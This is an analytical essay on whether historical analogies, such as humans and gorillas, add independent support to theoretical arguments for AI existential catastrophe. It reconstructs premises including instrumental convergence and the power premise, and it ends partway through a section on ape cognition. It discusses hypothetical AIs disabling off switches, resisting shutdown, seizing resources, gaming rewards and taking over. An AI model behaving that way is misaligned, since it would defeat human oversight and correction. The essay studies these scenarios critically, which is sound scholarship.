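# Do historical analogies add independent support to theoretical arguments for AI catastrophe?

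## What it means for two arguments to share a premise

Some researchers and philosophers think that advanced AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Their theoretical arguments start from general claims about goals, intelligence and how any competent goal-directed system would behave. Their historical analogies start from something that has already happened and infer that AI will go similarly. These analogies draw on a few familiar cases: humans and the other great apes, modern humans and Neanderthals, natural selection and what humans ended up wanting, and the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. Writers on AI risk often use both kinds of argument in the same essay, and it is often unclear how one bears on the other.

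Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used both kinds of argument within three paragraphs of *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). He first wrote that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably wish they hadn't, since they are now endangered. He then imagined a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, it has an incentive to disable its own off switch, and perhaps to get rid of anyone who might interfere. The coffee example is an instance of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

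A reader who gets this far has met a comparison and an argument, and may well count two reasons to worry. Are there two?

Right after discussing the gorillas, Russell asked why, specifically, advanced AI would be a problem, and the coffee robot is part of his answer. This order suggests that the gorillas serve to introduce the subject. But the comparison can also naturally be read as evidence in its own right, since a more intelligent species did once appear and its relatives fared badly as a result. If this is evidence, it should carry some weight even for a reader who finds the coffee robot argument silly.

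Russell's two arguments share a premise, meaning a claim that both need, so that both fail if it is false. The coffee robot argument, if it works, shows that a machine would resist interference, but not that it would win. For that, Russell needs the power premise, which is that a large enough advantage in intelligence lets its holder take control from those who resist. The gorilla comparison needs the same premise. Someone who rejects it loses both of Russell's reasons at once, so it is a mistake to count them as two independent reasons.

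How much a shared premise matters depends on how strong the theoretical argument is by itself, which is disputed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) presents self-preservation as useful for virtually any final goal. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that arguments of this kind need a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If Thorstad is right, a historical argument that didn't need the thesis would be very valuable, while one that tacitly relied on it would be worthless to a reader he had persuaded.

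### Attempts to count the arguments

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Richard Ngo (2019) separated six arguments that he had previously seen as facets of one idea. The oldest, which he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, is that a superintelligent AI would in effect maximize something, that nobody can write down human values precisely, and that optimizing hard for anything else leads the AI to seize control. The other five are roughly that nobody knows how to build a system that actually tries to meet even a perfect specification; that AI systems might outcompete people economically until nobody can correct them; that no human can safely be trusted with absolute power; that obedient AI can still be misused or fail by accident; and that the size of AI's impact is reason enough to prepare for it.

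Two of the historical cases appear in this list, in different roles. Evolution appears in the argument about building a system with the intended goal, where Ngo calls it a motivating example. Natural selection selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans have other goals. Human dominance is a premise in the strong version of the argument from large impacts. In that argument, humans control the world because of their intelligence, so much more intelligent entities will probably control our future unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

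Ngo called the six arguments distinct, meaning that a person can believe any one of them without believing the others. He also said that most of them originate from or build on the oldest. These statements are compatible only because distinctness in this sense is a weak property. A person can accept one argument and reject another that relies on the same premise, as long as the rejected one also depends on something else. Six arguments can therefore be distinct and still all fail because of one false premise.

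Ngo was unsure how much weight to give the fact that there were six arguments. He wrote that more arguments for a conclusion generally make it more likely, but that weak arguments are easy to make up, and that when a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, this is a warning sign of motivated thinking. He added that the problem is worse because nobody had made clear which assumptions the arguments share. But he also gave an example that points the other way, which he credits to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a worried person could have listed deliberate use, accidental use, a runaway chain reaction and political instability, and the general worry would have been sound even though the list was untidy.

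Ngo could have made more of the nuclear example. All four worries share the premise that the bomb can be built and will be enormously powerful. This doesn't count against them, because the premise was true and physicists had grounds for it that didn't come from the four worries. Sharing a premise matters when the premise is in doubt, because adding more arguments that assume it won't remove the doubt.

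Katja Grace and Nathan Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, made the comparison easier by writing each argument out in steps. Their list, which the research group AI Impacts published, includes one argument of the theoretical kind ("competent non-aligned agents") and one of the historical kind ("second species"). Side by side, and slightly condensed, they look like this:

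| | Competent non-aligned agents | Second species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Humans will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously | Humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognition and coordination |
| AI's goals | Humans won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare | (no step) |
| From ability to control | The systems will be highly competent, and so gain the power to achieve their goals | A "species" with abilities superior to ours will become dominant in the same way, and AI will be one |
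| Conclusion | AIs will control the future and direct it against human interests | AI will dominate humans |

The two claims in the third row are nearly the same, as the counterarguments Grace and Young list under each argument confirm. Against the first argument, they object that there are many forms of power and that competence may not trump all the others. Against the second, they object that intelligence does not generally bring dominance among animals, since elephants have not obviously dominated beetles. Both objections target the power premise, so anyone persuaded by one should be persuaded by the other. The second row shows a difference between the arguments. The second species argument has no step about what AI will want, and without one it supports the conclusion that AI will dominate but not that the result will be catastrophic.

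Grace and Young warn in a footnote that their ten arguments are "often not pointing to independent scenarios or using independent evidence", and that some describe the same causal path to the same disaster using different concepts. The footnote does not identify which ones. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had the same worry about surveying people on the arguments. The commenter thought it would be a poor question to ask how far each argument moved them, because the answer depends on which of the others they have already taken in. The commenter suggested asking instead how likely a catastrophe would seem to someone who had encountered only that argument.

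Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI for unstated assumptions and found many bold claims with little support. They looked mainly for material and political conditions that the papers left out, such as access to chips and investment. They did not ask whether one argument depends on another, but premises have to be stated before anyone can compare them.

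### What makes an analogy a good argument

An argument by analogy reasons from a known case, the source S, to an unknown one, the target T. Its premises are that S has properties P and Q and that T has P, and its conclusion is that T also has Q. In the gorilla comparison, S is the arrival of humans among the great apes and T is the arrival of advanced AI among humans. P is the presence of a newcomer far more intelligent than anyone already there, and Q is the newcomer's control over everyone else's fate.

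An analogy's form does not by itself make its conclusion likely. Todd Davies and Stuart Russell (1987) showed why in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, using two 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchbacks. If one is worth about $3,500, the other very probably is too. But if one is red, we learn nothing about the colour of the other. Both inferences have the same form and true premises, and the cars are equally similar in each, so the first must be better because of something we know about cars.

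Davies and Russell set two conditions on that background knowledge. First, it must justify the inference, so that the conclusion follows once we add it to the premises. This condition alone is too easy to satisfy. We could add the rule that every 1982 Mustang of this type is worth $3,500, and the conclusion would follow, but the first car would be irrelevant because we could apply the rule directly to the second car. The other condition, which they call the non-redundancy problem, is that the background knowledge must not yield the conclusion from facts about the target alone, so the source case has to add something we did not already know.

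Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, told the story in more detail. Bob does not know what his car is worth and cannot calculate it. He hears that Sue, who owns the same model in the same condition, has been offered $3,500 for hers as a trade-in, and he concludes that he could get about the same. Bob already knew that make, model, design, engine, condition and year together determine a car's value, but not what that value was. Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a determination rule. Under such a rule, two things that agree on F also agree on G, or F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y). The simplest sort has the form "either all of them or none of them". For example, someone who is sure that either all cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge pay a toll or none do needs to watch only one car to learn which.

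In the gorilla analogy, the background knowledge could be the rule that a far more intelligent newcomer always takes control. Someone who already believes this can apply it directly to AI, so for them the comparison is redundant in Davies and Russell's sense and adds nothing to a theoretical argument that contains the same rule. The background knowledge could instead be a determination rule, under which the gap in intelligence determines who ends up in control, and we look at the apes to find out which side that is. The comparison then adds information, but the rule is very demanding. It implies that only the gap matters, and not how many newcomers there are, whether they depend on the incumbents, or whether the incumbents designed them.

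Russell has done much to popularize the comparison, and Shah, in *Can We Really Control AI?*, attributes the name "gorilla problem" to him. Neither the 2016 article nor Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, states which background knowledge the comparison rests on. The 2019 article uses apes for a more modest purpose, to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that by this reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless too, which does not help the chimpanzees. This counterexample to Kelly works without requiring AI to resemble humans in any way, but it leaves open whether AI would take control.

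Demanding a full determination rule from every historical case would be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out that such rules are at least as hard to justify as the analogies they are meant to support. Medical researchers learn from testing drugs on animals without knowing every factor that matters. The justification condition is therefore best treated as a matter of degree. The non-redundancy condition is harder to relax, since an analogy that adds no new information is not evidence, however well justified it is. The same entry lists a textbook guideline that several analogies for one conclusion make the argument stronger, but the guideline ignores premises the analogies might share.

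### Assuming a premise and supporting it

An analogy *assumes* a premise if the analogy fails without that premise, and *supports* a premise if the source case is evidence that the premise is true. The two are easy to confuse because in both, the premise appears alongside a case that seems to fit it.

An example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), illustrates the difference. You know that Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but the girl's looks give you no reason to think she is not Jocelyn, because you had to rule out Jocelyn before you could take those looks as a sign of Jessica. Seeing a passport in Jessica's name would have given you such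 a reason.

Humans are more intelligent than gorillas and decide what happens to them. To treat this as a case of intelligence bringing power, we have to think that intelligence gave humans this control, rather than something else that humans had and gorillas lacked. If our only reason for thinking so is that intelligence brings power, the analogy relies on the same premise as the theoretical argument and adds no independent support. Evidence from biologists and historians about what actually gave humans the advantage would be more independent.

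Real cases are seldom as clear-cut as the twins. Humans are both the most intelligent apes and the dominant ones. That is somewhat more likely if intelligence tends to bring power, so the case gives that premise some support even before anyone has looked into the causes. An analogy can also support one premise while assuming another. The ape case may be evidence about intelligence and power, but it is not evidence about what goals AI systems will have, so an argument from it to catastrophe needs another source for that premise.

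To assess a historical case, we need to know which premises it assumes, which it supports, and why its result would apply to AI. The last requires a transfer premise, the claim that what held in the source case holds for AI because the relevant causes are the same. The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose criteria the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, had a similar requirement for analogies in science. The known similarity must be causally connected to the property being inferred, and the analogy fails if someone has shown that an essential part of that connection is missing in the target. Bob can rely on Sue's offer because dealers price both cars by the same features. Even if a historian established beyond doubt why one human society overpowered another, a reader would still need a reason to think that the same causes operate between people and machines.

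## The theoretical argument and the premises it needs

We have to write out the theoretical argument before we can tell which of its premises a historical case shares. Its main early sources are papers by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that, like Russell's coffee robot, will resist anyone who tries to switch it off. It will also try to get more hardware and energy because they would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. It will protect that goal, because a later version with a different one would play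 less chess. On his website, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he listed ways such a system might get other people's resources, from trade to murder.

All this assumes that the robot pursues its goal consistently. For this assumption, Omohundro relied on the expected utility theorem from economics. On his reading, an agent either acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) or leaves itself open to losing resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report that philosophers have since questioned whether avoiding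 such losses leads so directly to maximizing anything.

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. He listed five convergent means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He thought that even a modest goal might not limit an agent's pursuit of resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, if no other action served its goal better.

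Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a claim about power, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) calls the first mover thesis: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence and shape the future as it liked. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017) reconstructs the book's reasoning and includes a separate premise, "Superpower", that a superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control.

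With every step made explicit, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans will build AI systems that are far more intelligent than people and that act to achieve goals.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Optimizing a learner for one target tends to produce a system that pursues something else that went along with the target during training (the proxy premise).
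4. Agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
5. Some systems with unintended goals will pursue those means to a degree that, if they succeed, permanently disempowers humanity.
6. A large enough advantage in intelligence lets its holder take control from those who resist (the power premise).

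So AI systems will probably disempower humanity. It doesn't follow that this would be a catastrophe, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad quotes, makes that a separate premise.

### What orthogonality and instrumental convergence leave out

Premises 2 and 4, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, are the famous ones, but the argument also needs the proxy premise to establish what goals training will produce and the power premise to establish who would win a conflict. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence would both be true even if every laboratory succeeded in training superintelligent systems that care about people. Someone could still have built a system with other goals, and the systems would still gather resources, which they would use to help people. Both premises would also be true if the systems wanted something bizarre, fought humanity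 for it and lost.

Bostrom acknowledged the first gap in a footnote, writing that orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. The second gap is harder to spot in his paper, because much of his discussion of technology and resources concerns a "singleton", a superintelligent agent that already has no significant rivals and can set global policy by itself. He conceded that where several agents of similar power compete, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

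Bales and colleagues ask separately why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why this would lead to catastrophe and why anyone would deploy such systems. Instrumental convergence is an answer to the first question only. For the second, they give three possible routes. An AI might be so good at tasks useful for gaining power that it prevails, which they call supercapability. Capable AIs might become very numerous, because software is easy to copy, and take power by cooperating. Or humans might hand power over, as militaries might with drones.

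Only the first route needs premise 6 as it stands, so a reader who rejects that premise can still worry about the other two routes. Evidence about what intelligence achieves against resistance is almost irrelevant to a handover that nobody resists.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom's case for orthogonality is a priori. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

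This supports a weak thesis, that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. The strong thesis is that the systems people actually build may well have such goals, however intelligent they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses advocates of treating support for the weak thesis as support for the strong one. It also describes an even stronger thesis, that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. If they are, and if only a tiny fraction of all possible goals are compatible with human survival, then a superintelligence is almost certain to have goals incompatible with human survival.

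That last inference treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, but no developer chooses goals that way. The essay gives several reasons to expect a connection. The simplest is that nearly all developers want AI that people can live with, which may be no harder to build than any other kind. Another is that a system may have to acquire some real sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well. The essay presents these as speculations, but the weak thesis doesn't rule any of them out.

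Bostrom did make one claim about likelihood, that an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, but less obvious if the system learns from examples. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares values with faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. She suspects that leaving something vital out of human values is a mistake like the child's, which a system trained on examples would be unlikely to make.

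The strong thesis therefore needs evidence about training. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes the claim that a superintelligence could in principle have any final goal from the claim that current methods can in practice produce an enormous variety of goals that researchers struggle to predict or shape. The proxy premise is part of the case for the practical claim.

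The argument's defenders describe two ways training can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the designers reward the wrong thing. For example, a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game circled to collect them and never finished the race. In goal misgeneralization, the designers reward the right thing, but the system learns a goal that matches the reward only in the situations it met during training. Experiments have produced both failures, but this does not settle what will happen in more capable systems.

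### Useful means and catastrophic ones

Instrumental convergence also has weak and strong versions, of which Thorstad distinguishes three. The weakest is that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The next is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that these agents would be likely to pursue those means to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

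Each stronger claim needs its own argument. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Bostrom combined the first two claims when he wrote that certain means would help with many goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

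One defence of the strongest claim is that people will deploy misaligned AI systems, and that misaligned systems would seek power whatever the harm. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but the defence needs a system that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or one that values something else enough to outweigh its reluctance. He grants that training sometimes produces unintended goals, but he thinks the known examples are far less extreme than this and that many depend on very simple systems. He also argues that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible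 moral reasons.

The GPT-4o example supports a weaker conclusion than Thorstad wants. It is good evidence that a model can recognize a monstrous plan, so it counts against the idea that a machine would take every instruction literally. But someone who fears that premise 5 is true can accept that a superintelligence would understand human morality perfectly well and still worry that it would act on something else.

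Another defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 about agents that move between a finite number of states, each carrying a reward R, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the value of the best course of action starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, a state has high power if an agent starting there can expect to do well on average across these reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved that, under most reward functions, states that leave more options open have at least as much power as states that leave fewer open, and that moving towards them tends to be optimal. "Most" here means most ways of reassigning the same rewards among the states.

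For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good, which is a single state, or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so in the other four the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad has three objections. The first is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but he finds little argument for this in their paper.

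He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 102, and by the same reasoning most agents would go there. Either the danger has an absurdly easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

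Thorstad's last objection is that a reassignment of rewards might not be a way the agent could easily have turned out. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Some reassignment of his values reverses that preference, and many more favor harming her once blackmail and murder are added to his options, but the existence of these reassignments doesn't make him more likely to hurt her.

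This last objection seems to me the most damaging, because it works against any argument that counts possible goals, including the one from statistical independence. It does not apply to an argument that training tends to produce bad goals in particular. If there is good evidence for the proxy premise, counting possible goals is unnecessary.

The best available reply comes from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who were answering a similar complaint by another critic, Rory Svarc, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They meant instrumental convergence only to take a few percentage points off the chance of successful alignment, not to prove that alignment will fail. They multiply three probabilities: that an AI will at some point seek power and self-preservation, that humans will be treating it very badly at the time, and that catastrophe follows if both are true. With invented values of 50,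 20 and 30 per cent, the product is 3 per cent, which would be enough for their purposes.

They also explain why an AI might go further than a power-seeking state usually does. States refrain from destroying each other partly because they fear retaliation, and deterrence requires roughly comparable power. Humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

I think this reply rebuts the demand for proof. It also fits Carlsmith's version, since he claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans, but it isn't enough to defend the claim that almost any superintelligence would. The point about deterrence also makes premise 5 depend on premise 6. Grace, arguing from the other side, relies on the same dependence. Controlling the universe would help her find romance, but she doesn't attempt it because it would be extraordinarily expensive and difficult. Whether an AI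 would attempt it depends on how much easier and less expensive it would be for the AI. Reasons to doubt the power premise are therefore also reasons to doubt that AI systems would try to take over at all.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Another objection is that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept the first premise for general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. They accept the second for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" has a different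 sense in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if it has the same sense in both, one of them is false.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. To be dangerous, the program must work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But the argument also requires that it never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why the program could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

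A defender can drop the assumption that AlphaGo+++ cannot have the second kind of thought. It may understand that people consider some things more important than Go, and still not care. An agent that uses its present goal to decide whether to give that goal up will usually keep it, for the reason Omohundro gave. Müller and Cannon consider a version of this, in which the AI has moral insight but no moral motivation. They reply that this version needs its own defence and makes orthogonality unnecessary. Perhaps it does make orthogonality unnecessary, but the danger remains, because premise 5 only needs a capable system that has bad goals and keeps them, whether or not intelligence and goals are independent in general.

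Bales and colleagues offer two further replies. First, they say the argument doesn't need a unified notion of general intelligence, because what matters is being very good at the particular tasks that bring power. Second, they point to people in history who threatened large parts of humanity without undergoing the moral self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. These people had general intelligence, so it doesn't guarantee good goals at the human level. No human case can settle whether a much higher level of intelligence would.

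### Whether the more intelligent side wins

Grace devotes more than half of her list of gaps to the claim that superhuman AI could overpower humanity. She observes that people introducing AI risk often begin with humanity's triumph over other species through intelligence and infer that something more intelligent would triumph over humanity. She thinks they are wrong about why humans succeeded.

She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of what Bob has comes from the intelligence of the many people who lived between them and passed on what they learned. He also benefits from coordination on a scale that Alice couldn't imagine.

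If this is right, being twice as intelligent as any person would give an AI a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone uses, not technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, working on it. To outdo a whole society, AI systems would need to match the combined work of its members.

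This is a good objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman system could quickly take over. It is weaker against large numbers of systems, and Grace doesn't claim otherwise. She guesses that AI would beat humans both at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. The objection still holds on access, because a person's power depends on rights, property, jobs and the trust of others, and humans can withhold all of these from AI systems. If the wages for an AI's work go to its owner, for example, the AI doesn't grow richer by working.

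She also questions how large the advantage would be. The AI's opponents would be humans with AI tools, which narrows the gap. People might also prefer a less capable assistant they trust. Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a competent adult, and even a superintelligence might be unable to forecast the weather much further ahead than meteorologists can.

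Grace also looks at differences among humans. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of world domination. She answers the objection that humans are too alike for this to tell us much by citing chess ratings. About 2,000 points separate the best players from the worst, while estimates of the gap between amateur and random play run from 400 to 2,800. The human range is therefore wide, at least in chess. But the earnings figures come from people living under laws that limit what the cleverest can take, so they are poor evidence about a conflict in which one side ignores the rules.

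Grace also runs the argument with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they can do things that no individual can. Still, few people expect them to end human control of the future. A defender of the argument can answer that corporations consist of humans, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough. Grace replies that the original argument then has to include these conditions.

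None of this refutes premise 6, and Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. But it does show that the premise commits its defenders to very little. The premise leaves open whether the relevant intelligence belongs to an individual or a society, and how large an advantage is "large enough", so a defender can always explain a failure by saying that the advantage was too small. A historical case could help a great deal if it showed what kind of advantage was decisive and how big it was.

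### What supports each premise

The premises rest on different kinds of support, and several of them already draw on history.

| Premise | What its defenders offer | Kind of support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Capable, goal-directed AI | Evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers can too; the expected utility theorem | Historical case; formal result |
| 2. Orthogonality | Planning can serve any goal; dangerous people who never questioned their aims | A priori; historical cases |
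| 3. Proxy premise | Failures in trained systems; natural selection and human desires | Experiments; historical case |
| 4. Instrumental convergence | Resources and survival help with most goals; the theorem about options | A priori; formal result |
| 5. Pursuit to the point of disempowerment | Weak deterrence and hostile treatment | A priori, with help from premise 6 |
| 6. Power premise | Human dominance over other animals; ways in which a superintelligence could gain power | Historical case; a priori |

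The philosopher David Chalmers makes the historical argument for the first premise, a modest one. He argues that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, nothing in principle prevents humans from producing it artificially. Omohundro also appealed to evolution, arguing that competitors exploit each other's irrationality and natural selection removes it.

The borrowing matters most for the power premise. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a description of the book, makes the same point and then adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. In these passages the comparison is part of the theoretical argument. A reader who accepts premise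 6 because humans dominate other animals has already counted that evidence and shouldn't count it again when someone presents the gorillas as a separate reason to worry.

The premise has some support that doesn't depend on comparisons with animals. Bales and colleagues suggest that superintelligent systems could run sophisticated disinformation campaigns, develop new military technologies and make money on the stock market. How strongly these examples support the premise depends on Grace's question about room for improvement, since human competitors adapt in each of these activities.

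Defenders of the proxy premise draw on history too, as when Ngo used natural selection as a motivating example. But researchers can also test that premise by training a system and observing what it pursues. Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence trying to take control from people who resist, so defenders of the power premise have to rely more on past cases.

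## Humans and the other great apes

Human dominance over other animals is the main historical support for the power premise, and writers on AI risk usually illustrate it with our closest relatives. In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned 200 symbols, with Ed Witten, a leading string theorist. He said their brains are basically the same, though Witten's is a little larger and perhaps wired slightly differently. He argued that the differences can't be very complicated, because only 250,000 generations have passed since the last common ancestor, yet they took our lineage from using broken branches to building ballistic missiles. Chimpanzees are about twice as strong as fit men of the same weight, but their fate now depends much more on what humans do than on what they do themselves. Bostrom suggested that our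 fate may come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* defines the gorilla problem as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that humans are going to build machines with more of it, so humans will have to keep control indefinitely over things more powerful than themselves.

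Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls this the "second species" argument and sets it out in more steps. Intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which is how they control the world. AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks that maintain this control. If those AIs don't want to obey people, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

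Carlsmith (2024) gives the shortest version of the argument in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*. His premise is that artificial general intelligences would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and his conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

Carlsmith's premise already states that the AIs are more powerful, so nothing about chimpanzees could support it. The comparison only conveys what it is like to be the weaker party. Russell does argue from intelligence to power, but the inference follows almost directly from his definitions. His 2022 article measures a machine's intelligence by how well it can be expected to achieve its goals, and defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals whatever others want or do. A machine that can be expected to achieve its goals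 even when people try to stop it therefore has power by definition. This argument doesn't need the gorilla comparison, and the open question is whether anyone will build a machine that is intelligent in this sense.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* reconstructs the reasoning in steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. Humans dominate other animals primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities.
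   - (a) When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get their way.
   - (b) The reason is that humans are more cognitively capable.
2. So if another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future, which will then lose most of its value.
3. AI will be that species.

Step 1(a) is an observation that few people would dispute for gorillas. Step 1(b) is the power premise stated as a fact about the past. It is a claim about causes, so we can't confirm it just by seeing who controls the land. The comparison's value as evidence depends on what researchers have found about how humans came to dominate.

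### What gave humans the advantage

Bostrom considered one rival explanation, that humans owe their position to technology. He accepted technology as the proximate cause but took the human mind to be the ultimate cause, since everything people have achieved depends on the small changes that produced that mind. This is true, but it shows only that those changes were necessary, as hands were. The power premise is the stronger claim that a large enough advantage in intelligence is sufficient for control.

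Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the decisive human ability is learning from other people. Useful techniques accumulate over many lifetimes, so people don't have to invent, or even understand, most of what they rely on. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes some of Henrich's evidence. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory and in some games where the best strategy is to be unpredictable. Some human societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats after they became isolated and their populations fell too low.

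Henrich also discusses European explorers who died in places where other people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-stocked naval ships into the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in Australia while living largely on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

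These episodes are a rough natural experiment. The explorers and the local people had the same kind of brain, so the difference in how they fared must have come mostly from what they knew. But because intelligence barely varied, the episodes can't show how much larger differences in intelligence matter. Such differences can limit what is learned from others, which is why a chimpanzee adopted by an Inuit family would not have learned to build a kayak.

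Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests covered space, quantities, and cause and effect, while the social tests covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone is trying to do. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tests, with about 68 per cent correct. On the social tests, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes roughly half that. If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test.

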